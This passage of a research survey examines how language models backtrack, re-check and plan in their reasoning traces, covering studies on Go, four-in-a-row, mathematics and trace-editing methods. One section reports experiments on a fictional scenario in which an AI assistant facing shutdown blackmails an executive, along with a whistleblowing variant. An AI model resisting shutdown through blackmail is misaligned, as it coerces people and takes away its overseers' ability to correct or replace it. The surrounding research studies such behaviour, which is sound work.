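Some failures came from misreading coordinates or losing track of the stones, not from the search itself. A well-organised search of a misread board would still get a low score. In a small test with ten problems per model, models gave the equivalent answer only 60% of the time when the researchers rotated the board by 180 degrees.

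Bai and colleagues also tracked the share of effort that went to the correct first move as each search went on, which is more direct evidence of the search procedure. Both programs concentrated on a move early and stayed with it, KataGo faster and more strongly. In the models' traces, the share was scattered and kept rising and falling. Monte Carlo tree search settles because it adds up the results of every simulation below a move, so each new result changes the total proportionally less. The traces show little sign of such a running total.

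## How often backtracking and re-checking correct an error

An extracted search tree shows where a trace backtracked, but not whether backtracking helped. After writing "wait", a model may fix a mistake, confirm a right answer, confirm a wrong one, or abandon a good approach for a bad one. Studies that count these outcomes mostly find that corrections are rare and that traces with more backtracking fail more often. Hard problems cause both backtracking and failure, so the second finding doesn't by itself show that backtracking is harmful.

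### After the first answer

Re-checking is simplest to measure in the text a model writes after it already has an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every answer proposal, meaning a line that states a candidate answer at which the reasoning model could stop. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%. The text between consecutive proposals counts as a reflection, and an automatic checker scored the proposals before and after it.

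More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The tokens a model generated after first proposing an answer made up 17% to 48% of its total and raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how well self-correction works, because most first answers were right and a trace that proposes the same answer four times adds three confirmations to the count. If 80% of first answers are right and reflection raises this to 82%, the model has fixed a net 10% of its wrong answers, which is poor but not negligible.

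The measure also ignores everything before the first proposed answer. If a model drops a wrong method halfway and then reaches the right answer, the measure counts its first try as correct. The results are therefore evidence about re-checking finished answers, not about backtracking before the model reaches one. The models re-checked more on the easier problem sets, which suggests that re-checking is more a routine than a response to uncertainty.

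Reflections in training data mainly improve a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models on traces cut off after one to six proposed answers, using the same number of training tokens each time. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces with six proposed answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3.

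### Counting changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in a trace. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces from checkpoints saved along the way. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, they did this separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car.

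The detector has two stages. A program first searches the trace for cues such as "wait", "scratch that", "misread" or "dead end", and a trace without a cue counts as having no shift. If there is a cue, GPT-4o judges whether the model really revised its plan by rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases count as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, although any two annotators agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

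The paper defines an "aha" event much more strictly. The event belongs to a problem and a checkpoint, not to a single trace, and it has three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a ceiling.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a shift was below a ceiling.
3. At this checkpoint, traces with a shift succeed more often than traces overall, by more than a set margin.

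All three thresholds default to 1/8. With eight traces per problem at each checkpoint, the first two conditions therefore require that the model has never solved the problem before and never shifted on it. Suppose at the next checkpoint three of eight traces contain a shift and succeed, while the other five fail. The success rate is 100% with a shift and 37.5% overall, so this counts as an "aha" event.

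The strict detector flagged only 1.79% of samples. We can infer little about ordinary backtracking from this rate, because the definition excludes every problem the model had already solved at least once. The third condition also establishes only a correlation, so even a qualifying event does not show that the shift caused the success.

Ordinary shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common with training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a way of correcting it.

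### Why hard problems distort the comparison

Models explore more when a problem is hard. For example, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that in mathematics traces, models proposed new hypotheses more often as problems got harder. Traces with backtracking therefore come disproportionately from hard problems, so they would fail more often than other traces even if every backtrack helped. The invented numbers below show how large this effect can be.

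| Problems | Right, with backtracking | Right, without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |

Backtracking raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy problems and by 10 on hard ones. In the pooled row, it appears to lower accuracy by 46.5 points because nine tenths of the traces with backtracking come from hard problems. When easy and hard problems are weighted equally, accuracy is 62.5% with backtracking and 55% without it.

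The mix of tasks similarly affected the pooled result of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro. About 83% of the small model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. Traces with a shift were right more often on crosswords (20% against 10%) but less often on mathematics (14% against 33%). If the traces with and without a shift are both reweighted to match the task mix of all traces, the overall accuracy gap between them shrinks from 13.9 points to about 7.

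Mathematics problems also differ from one another, and comparing traces of the same problem reduces the penalty for a shift from 18.4 points to 8.3. More than half of the apparent harm therefore came from which problems the model shifted on. On crosswords, the same comparison reduces the advantage of a shift from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Comparisons that remove the difference in difficulty

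In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models. To control for differences between questions, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's score on a measure and from its correctness, then correlated the two results. For most models, traces that spent a larger share of their text reviewing earlier work were still less likely to be right. On mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were more likely to be right when they spent a larger share on review. A larger share of steps in abandoned branches predicted failure in all ten models.

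This controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for trouble the model runs into during a particular attempt. A trace with an early mistake has more to review and abandon, and it is also less likely to succeed, even if the reviewing helps. Feng and colleagues picked the attempt with the smallest share of abandoned steps out of 64, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points. They treat this as causal evidence, but selecting a trace does not change it, so the test shows only that abandoned steps predict failure well. Their separate experiments, which delete failed branches from traces, are better evidence that those branches cause harm.

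The timing of backtracks has the same difficulty. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) scored the backtracking in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems, in *The Shape of Overthinking*. On the 2024 problems, the first clear backtrack typically came about 2,000 words into correct traces and 3,000 words into wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, backtracks made up 4–5% of segments in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. They conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success and that late clusters are associated with failure.

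That seems right as a description, and it could help decide when to stop a model. But the main comparison pools all the problems, so late clusters of backtracking may partly reflect harder problems. Correct traces also tend to end soon after the model settles on an answer, which leaves little backtracking near the end.

For a cleaner comparison, researchers can sample many continuations from the same partial trace and compare the accuracy of those that backtrack at that point with those that don't. Both groups share the same problem and earlier mistakes, and random sampling determines which continuations begin with "wait". Researchers can also force or forbid backtracking and measure the effect on accuracy.

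d'Aliberti and Ribeiro forced it. They had the model answer every problem, then asked again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, although spontaneous shifts had gone with lower accuracy. Crosswords gained less than half a point and Rush Hour almost nothing.

On mathematics, the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones, which suggests the model was poor at judging which answers to change. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with. All the added sentences tested asked the model to reconsider, so the extra text itself may also account for part of the gain.

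*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with and without backtracking. In its Spatial-Gym environment, a model draws a path through a grid one move at a time while obeying several rules, and in one version it can undo moves. Weaker models backtracked more. The median attempt by Magistral Small took about 2.2 steps for every step in the final path, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight models.

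Allowing backtracking raised the accuracy of several weak models by 1.1 to 2.7 points, so that correlation alone doesn't show that backtracking hurts. The gains are small, since 1.1 points is only five or six of the 500 puzzles. The strongest models lost 1.8 to 5.8 points, but these losses are hard to attribute to backtracking itself because those models hardly used it. Kaesberg and colleagues note that the strongest models also lost accuracy when the task changed from writing a whole path at once to choosing single moves, so they may be sensitive to the format.

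Backtracking helped models avoid getting stuck. GPT-OSS-120B reached the end of the path in 94% of puzzles with backtracking and 85% without it, but it satisfied all the rules less often. Undoing moves helps a model escape a visible dead end, but the model has to detect broken rules on its own.

### A model that changes its answer without writing

Cui and Ye (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that writes no trace. Before it answers, it passes its internal state through the same four layers many times, 30 in this study. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

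The test had 260 questions with four options each. A case counts as backtracking if one option leads for at least three passes in a row, another option later does the same, and the second is the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the rest. They ended on the right answer 52% of the time. The 34% is presumably a relative gain, from about 39% to 52%, because a gain of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

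Huginn's backtracks differ from written shifts partly because the model is leaving an unfinished guess based on similarity. When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, it first favored "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the option it left was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. If the model never moves off such a guess, its answer stays wrong. In a written trace, a shift usually comes after the model has already worked on an approach, often because that approach is failing.

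The measures also differ: Cui and Ye count every lasting change of answer, whereas the detector for written traces finds only those the model states. Recovery is easier in multiple choice than on an open mathematics problem, because a model that leaves a wrong option and picks another at random has a one-in-three chance of being right. Cui and Ye ran each question with 25 different orders of the options, but they report the accuracy gain across all questions, not within each one. Their result is good evidence that a model can revise an answer internally, but weaker evidence that the revision causes the higher accuracy.

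### What reinforcement learning changes

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model backtracked on quantum field theory problems before and after reinforcement learning. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it already backtracked often. They counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 100 attempts at each of 80 problems.

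| Backtracks per trace | All attempts | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking, but backtracking became less common in wrong attempts and more common in correct ones. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model learned to concentrate its backtracking on problems it can solve.

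Some of this change may only reflect which attempts now succeed. Accuracy rose from about 39% to 54%, and the newly solved problems are presumably harder ones that take more backtracking. But this probably doesn't explain all of the change. If the attempts that already succeeded had kept their average of 12.9 backtracks, the new successes would have to average about 41, well above the average for failed attempts before training. Comparing counts problem by problem would show how much of the change comes from the different set of successful attempts.

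The last row shows that a model can improve while backtracking less, so the number of backtracks is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. After imitating correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same starting model reached 58% on these problems, slightly better than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from research papers, with 25.0% against 19.5%.

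These traces averaged about 7,000 tokens, while the instructions in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiments limited mathematics answers to 750. That difference helps explain why backtracking was so common in these traces and shifts were so rare in those experiments. Repairing a sign error also counts as a backtrack here, but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro would not have counted it as a change of plan.

### What keyword counts miss

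A keyword count doesn't distinguish between different uses of "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates those that come before the point where the probability of the answer jumps from those that come after. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new thought, and after it, a check or restatement. A single Qwen trace in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) contains both kinds. At the first "wait", the model catches its misreading of the problem. At the twelfth, it reopens the question after it has already derived and double-checked its answer, 49.

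Models can also learn the style of long traces without learning the skill. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained stronger and weaker models on the same long traces. The weaker models wrote longer answers but gained little accuracy or lost some. Conversely, a model can change its approach without indicating it in the trace. Huginn does this, and so did Qwen on Countdown when it stopped commenting on failed combinations and just tried the next one.

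The most serious omission is the errors a model never notices. Under the judging instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning towards the best explanation, a self-contradiction counts as a backtrack if the model corrects it and as an unresolved contradiction if the model carries on. Ruling out an option in the ordinary course of elimination counts as neither. With both counts, one can estimate what share of its own errors a model catches. With only a count of "wait", one cannot tell whether a model makes few errors or overlooks them.

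## Editing and resampling traces to see which steps decide the answer

Researchers can test whether a step changed the answer by editing the trace or by resampling it, which means having the model write many new continuations from a chosen point. The two methods can give different results for the same step. This difference matters most for a board-game study that concludes from edited traces that models write out future moves but then don't use them.

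### The four-in-a-row tournament

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of effort. The models played a two-player game on a board with four rows and nine columns, taking turns to place a piece on any empty cell until one player won by lining up four. The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament of 1,404 games, four for each pair. They then analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, using GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves the player had considered.

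The trees were shallow. A tree's maximum depth is the number of alternating moves in its longest sequence, so a move and one reply make a depth of 2. The models' maximum depth averaged 1.78, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for human players of the same game, with experts looking further ahead. But that research inferred depth from the moves people chose, while the models' trees include only the lookahead the models wrote down.

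Breadth is the number of different first moves examined in a trace. In a regression with both measures, breadth predicted a model's win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth did not (p = 0.82). This doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from depth, because there were so few models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

### Four rules for turning a tree into a move

The researchers then tested four rules for how the models might use their trees to choose a move. All four rules use a function $h(s)$ that scores a board $s$. The function adds points for the player's central pieces and for patterns the player could still complete, such as three in a row, and subtracts points for the opponent's. Another parameter raises or lowers the weight of threats by whoever moves next. The researchers fitted these weights to each model's moves.

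The full-tree rule is minimax, the standard method for two-player games. It scores the end points of the tree and passes the values up, assuming that each side picks its best option:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}h(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is an end point}\\ \max_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the model moves next}\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ runs over the boards that follow $s$ in the tree. The myopic rule ignores everything after the first move and uses $V(s_i)=h(s_i)$ for the board $s_i$ that results from it. The discounted rule mixes the two. Except at end points, it uses

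$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max_{s'}V(s')$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum when the opponent moves next. A $\gamma$ of 1 gives the full-tree rule and a $\gamma$ of 0 gives the myopic one. The no-tree rule scores every legal first move with $h$, whether or not the trace mentions it. Under each rule, the probability of a move is

$$P(s_i)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

Suppose a trace includes two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The board scores 2 after A and 1 after B. The replies to A lead to boards that score −1 and 1.5, and the replies to B lead to boards that score 0.5 and 0.8. A third legal move, C, would score 1.5, but it is not in the trace.

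| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −1 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 44% |
| No tree (C is worth 1.5) | 2 | 1 | 51% |

Minimax selects B because the opponent has a strong reply to A, while the myopic rule selects A. The discounted rule switches from A to B once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.4. If the model plays A, this turn is evidence for the myopic rule, which gave that move the highest probability.

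The myopic rule fit better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable turns. When only one of the two predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. The rules that used the tree still beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidate moves in a trace helps predict the choice. It helped most for models that considered few moves, because much of their decision lies in which moves they consider at all.

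The researchers tested whether the fitting could tell the rules apart by simulating moves from the full-tree and myopic rules. For 12 of the 13 models, it identified the correct rule whichever one had generated the moves. When they repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function, the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, but $\gamma$ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, 0.44 is enough to change the move. The claim that models ignore deeper moves entirely is therefore too strong for these cases.

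Neither check addresses a possible bias against the full-tree rule. Most candidate moves in the traces have no replies below them. In 140 hand-annotated traces, there were 800 first moves and only 186 replies. The full-tree rule scores a candidate without replies straight after the model's own move, but it scores a candidate with replies after the opponent has added a piece, which will usually make the board look worse. If a model examines its favourite move most closely and then plays it, the full-tree rule will tend to predict some other move. The parameter for whoever moves next may correct part of this, but probably not all.

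The myopic rule also accounts for some of the opponent's threats. Because $h$ counts the opponent's open threes, the rule penalises a move that lets the opponent win next turn, even though it doesn't examine any replies. A model that found the same danger by writing out the reply would make the same choice, and we would classify it as myopic.

### Deleting parts of the trace

A second experiment in the study tested the role of lookahead without a scoring function. For three of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of the traces with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of every move simulated in it. The researchers deleted selected paragraphs, closed the reasoning block and had the model state its move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision, because the model could otherwise have copied its move from them.

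The table shows how often the move changed, in percent of turns, for each of the three models.

| Edit | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the decision and the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Then restore paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Then also restore paragraphs that simulate only replies | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

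Deleting only the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting the chosen move's branch had a large effect, so these models use their traces when they pick a move. Even without that branch, they picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns, perhaps because the opening paragraphs had already pointed to it or because the network could find it from the board.

Restoring the shallow paragraphs undid nearly all of the effect, and also restoring the paragraphs about replies added at most 2.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models choose by evaluating each candidate shallowly and that the deeper lookahead hardly matters.

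They offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. Attention may be poor at tracking a tree spread over a long text and passing values up it. The models may have learned a different rule, such as reacting to the most obvious threats. Or ignoring deep lookahead may be sensible, because the model's picture of the board becomes less reliable with every simulated move. If each simulated move has a 10% chance of introducing an error, a position four moves deep is wrong about a third of the time. The last explanation fits the Go traces in Bai and colleagues' study, where models misread coordinates and lost track of stones.

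The researchers also suggest that nothing forces a model to drop deliberation it does not use, as we would expect when GRPO rewards whole traces.

All of this evidence comes from one game. Nagar and Tan (2026) provide some indirect evidence from tic-tac-toe in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, where they used reinforcement learning to teach small language models to play. Training mainly strengthened the models' use of facts already in the prompt, such as whose turn it was, and the activations represented strategic ideas such as forks only weakly. This is compatible with myopic play, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than those in the tournament.

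### An immediate answer and a continued trace

The deletion experiment measures which text the model needs if it must answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of test can miss the steps that matter most. They compared it with resampling on 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces were one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

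The forced-answer test stops the trace after each sentence, adds the words that introduce a final answer, and samples 100 answers. A sentence counts as important if the distribution of answers changes from just before it to just after it.

For the resampling test, they generated 100 full continuations from just before a sentence $S$ and 100 from just after it. Some of the first group begin with a sentence $T$ that means the same as $S$, so these tell us little about what happens without $S$. Bogdan and colleagues kept only the continuations in which $T$ differs in meaning, and compared the answers:

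$$\text{importance}(S)=\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T \text{ in place of } S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big]$$

In the invented Game of 24 trace, $S$ could be the sentence that goes back to the four numbers. If 30% of the continuations without it reach 24 and 80% of those with it do, and we count only right and wrong answers, its importance is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

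One of the real problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward an answer of 20. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls. In sentence 13, the model plans to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

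The forced-answer test misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has only announced a calculation at that point, and it does no better than before if it has to answer immediately. The test instead attributes the improvement to the later calculation, which was almost certain to follow once the model had chosen that route.

The same pattern appeared across the 20 traces. Calculations had the largest effect under the forced-answer test, while sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or backtracked had the largest effect under resampling. Resampling is a cleaner comparison than the correlations in the previous section, so it gives better evidence that backtracking matters. But a backtrack that spoils a good solution scores as highly as one that fixes a bad one, so the result shows that backtracking changes answers but not whether it improves them on average.

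Bogdan and colleagues also traced links between sentences by blocking the network's attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the base-16 trace, the decision to recheck the answer 20 influenced a much later sentence identifying the conflict with 19, and another explaining it by the leading zero. Here the model did use a failed attempt still in its context. However, blocking attention puts the network in an unusual state, and across traces the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average).

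### Steps that come back after removal

After a step is deleted, the model may write the same idea again later in the resampled trace. For example, if the model backtracks to the original four numbers in a Game of 24 trace two sentences later than before, deleting the first backtrack will seem to have had no effect, even if backtracking at some point was essential.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistent an idea is. They resample from the sentence that expresses it, find the closest match to that sentence in the new continuation, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds until no close match appears. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears later.

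This second calculation can introduce selection bias, because continuations that never backtrack may be the ones in which the model happened to find the answer straight away. Selecting them would make backtracking look harmful for the same reason that comparing easy and hard problems does.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company will shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect, and planning also stood out in the mathematics traces.

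Not every trace depends on a few decisive sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the opening of each into a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Traces from prompts with a hint also contained "wait" 30% less often. A model's decision to backtrack can therefore depend on information that its trace never mentions, which a tree extracted from the text would not show.

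### Handwritten edits against resampled ones

Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point, as with a sentence written by hand. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and pick one with the desired meaning.

They inserted off-policy and resampled sentences expressing doubts, alternatives, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces from the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing one, then had the model continue reasoning. Off-policy sentences mostly changed the final outcome very little, while resampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. They conclude that off-policy edits can understate how much a trace matters.

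The immediate reactions to the inserted sentences give a more mixed picture, especially in mathematics, where Macar and colleagues repeated the test.

| Percent of insertions | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Changed the plan, handwritten | Changed the plan, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5 | 11.4 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0 | 7.1 | 78.5 | 87.4 |
| Mathematics | 9.2 | 32.3 | 64.7 | 55.1 |

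In mathematics, which is closer to the search problems in this literature, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. In the blackmail scenario, both kinds changed the plan about equally often at first, so the difference in outcomes must have arisen mostly later, as the model continued from either a generic handwritten remark or a resampled one that fitted the situation. A generic remark such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" gives the model little reason to abandon a particular plan.

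Handwritten text can also have large effects. Hao, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, 2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. At the start of the trace, they inserted a thought saying that the model should leave out a particular name, such as Einstein, and why. The name had appeared in over 99% of lists, and the insertion reduced this by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. The inserted thought stated a decision instead of raising a doubt, which probably explains much of the contrast with the blackmail scenario, so the content of an edit seems to matter at least as much as whether a person or the model wrote it.

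It also seems unlikely that models recognise edited traces and discount them for that reason. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had been. Even when the second half of the trace was missing, detection was mostly no better than chance on two of the three question sets. In a separate test, models were told that a single step was missing but located the gap only a few percent of the time. Deletions, at least, do not seem to stand out to models, though an edit can still disturb a model that doesn't detect it.

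### Whether this weakens the pruning result

Macar and colleagues' criticism applies only partly to the four-in-a-row experiment. They inserted sentences and let the model continue reasoning, whereas the four-in-a-row researchers deleted paragraphs and required an immediate move. The model therefore could not write the deleted lookahead again or contradict an odd sentence. Deleting the chosen branch changed up to 60% of moves, so the method can detect large effects.

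The forced-answer problem is more serious. The restored shallow paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which count as shallow because they name only the first move. If the model reached that verdict by writing out the opponent's replies, the verdict already reflects the lookahead, and deleting the lookahead afterwards would not change the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model does not need to reread its lookahead when it picks a move, but not whether the lookahead affected what the model wrote next.

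The researchers also never restored the deeper paragraphs without restoring the shallow ones first. A paragraph about a reply usually also names the first move, so restoring a few of those might have brought the move back just as well.

Other traces contain a lot of text that the model doesn't need. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, shortened correct mathematics traces by deleting steps as long as a forced answer stayed right in at least four of five samples and the remaining text stayed plausible. They first cut everything after the point where the model could already answer, and removed steps that gave the answer away. Even when they tried deletions in random order, only 22% to 33% of the remaining steps had to stay. It is therefore not surprising if a model can choose without a particular group of paragraphs,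 and this is weak evidence about lookahead specifically unless other text of the same length proves harder to remove.

Resampling would give a better test. Researchers could cut a four-in-a-row trace just before the model considers a reply, generate many continuations that do and do not look at that reply, and compare the final moves. If the moves were similar in both groups, the lookahead would not be affecting the choice. For now, the evidence for myopia comes from the deletion experiment and the fitted rules. These have different weaknesses but both support myopia, so deep lookahead probably has less influence than its place in the traces suggests, though it may still have some.

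Resampling a 144-sentence trace, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' data, can take more than 14,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, which could also help because it uses less compute and generates no new text. AttriCoT deletes each step of a fixed trace in turn, measures how the log-probability of every later step changes, and fits a linear model in which each earlier step adds to or subtracts from that log-probability. This takes about one pass through the network per step.

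On five sets of problems, AttriCoT nearly always identified influential steps better than Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test measured how far a later step's log-probability fell after deleting the highest-ranked steps, which is close to what AttriCoT fits. The comparison did not include resampling. AttriCoT can also overlook repeated information. If two sentences both state that 6 is 110 in binary, deleting either one leaves the other, so both may appear unimportant. Wei and colleagues' variant that also deletes pairs of steps did only slightly better, and a linear model cannot express that either sentence would be enough.

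AttriCoT examines only the text the model wrote, so it cannot show where another choice would have led and does not overturn the findings from resampling. But it does measure effects on intermediate steps, which the four-in-a-row experiment left out. Applied to the four-in-a-row traces, it could show whether removing the lookahead before the verdict "this move looks strong" makes that verdict much less likely.

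## Running explicit samplers on the base model and comparing with reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model already does, a sampler that sharpens the base model directly should perform about as well as the trained model. Such a sampler comes close to some trained models on easier mathematics problems but gains almost nothing on harder ones. There, taking a small share of the tokens from the trained model recovers most of the difference in performance.

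### The argument over pass@k

The main evidence for the sharpening view is the finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtake their trained versions at large $k$. *ProRL* (2025) argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. The two papers need not conflict, because they concern different amounts of training.

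In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and sampled each version 512 times on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The table shows pass@k in percent.

| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
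| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Both trained models keep their lead up to 128 attempts and lose it by 256. Some of the base models' late gains may be luck. The checker looks only at the final answer, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The models don't guess at random, but the smaller base model gave 9.4 different answers per 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for its trained version, so it had more chances to be right by accident.

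The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training recipe. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares models on six sets of mathematics problems. Applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% but left pass@64 almost unchanged, at 75.4% and 76.0%. OLMo-3 7B went through two other stages of training before RLVR, which then raised its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. The OLMo-3 result supports the *ProRL* side, although the Qwen3 base models needed more than 64 attempts to catch up.

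### Power sampling against GRPO

Karan and Du tested sharpening by running their Metropolis-Hastings sampler at power 4 on three models and comparing it with GRPO training on problems from the MATH dataset. MATH500 comes from the same dataset, while HumanEval and GPQA test whether the gains carry over to programming and graduate-level science. Accuracy is in percent.

| | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
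|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
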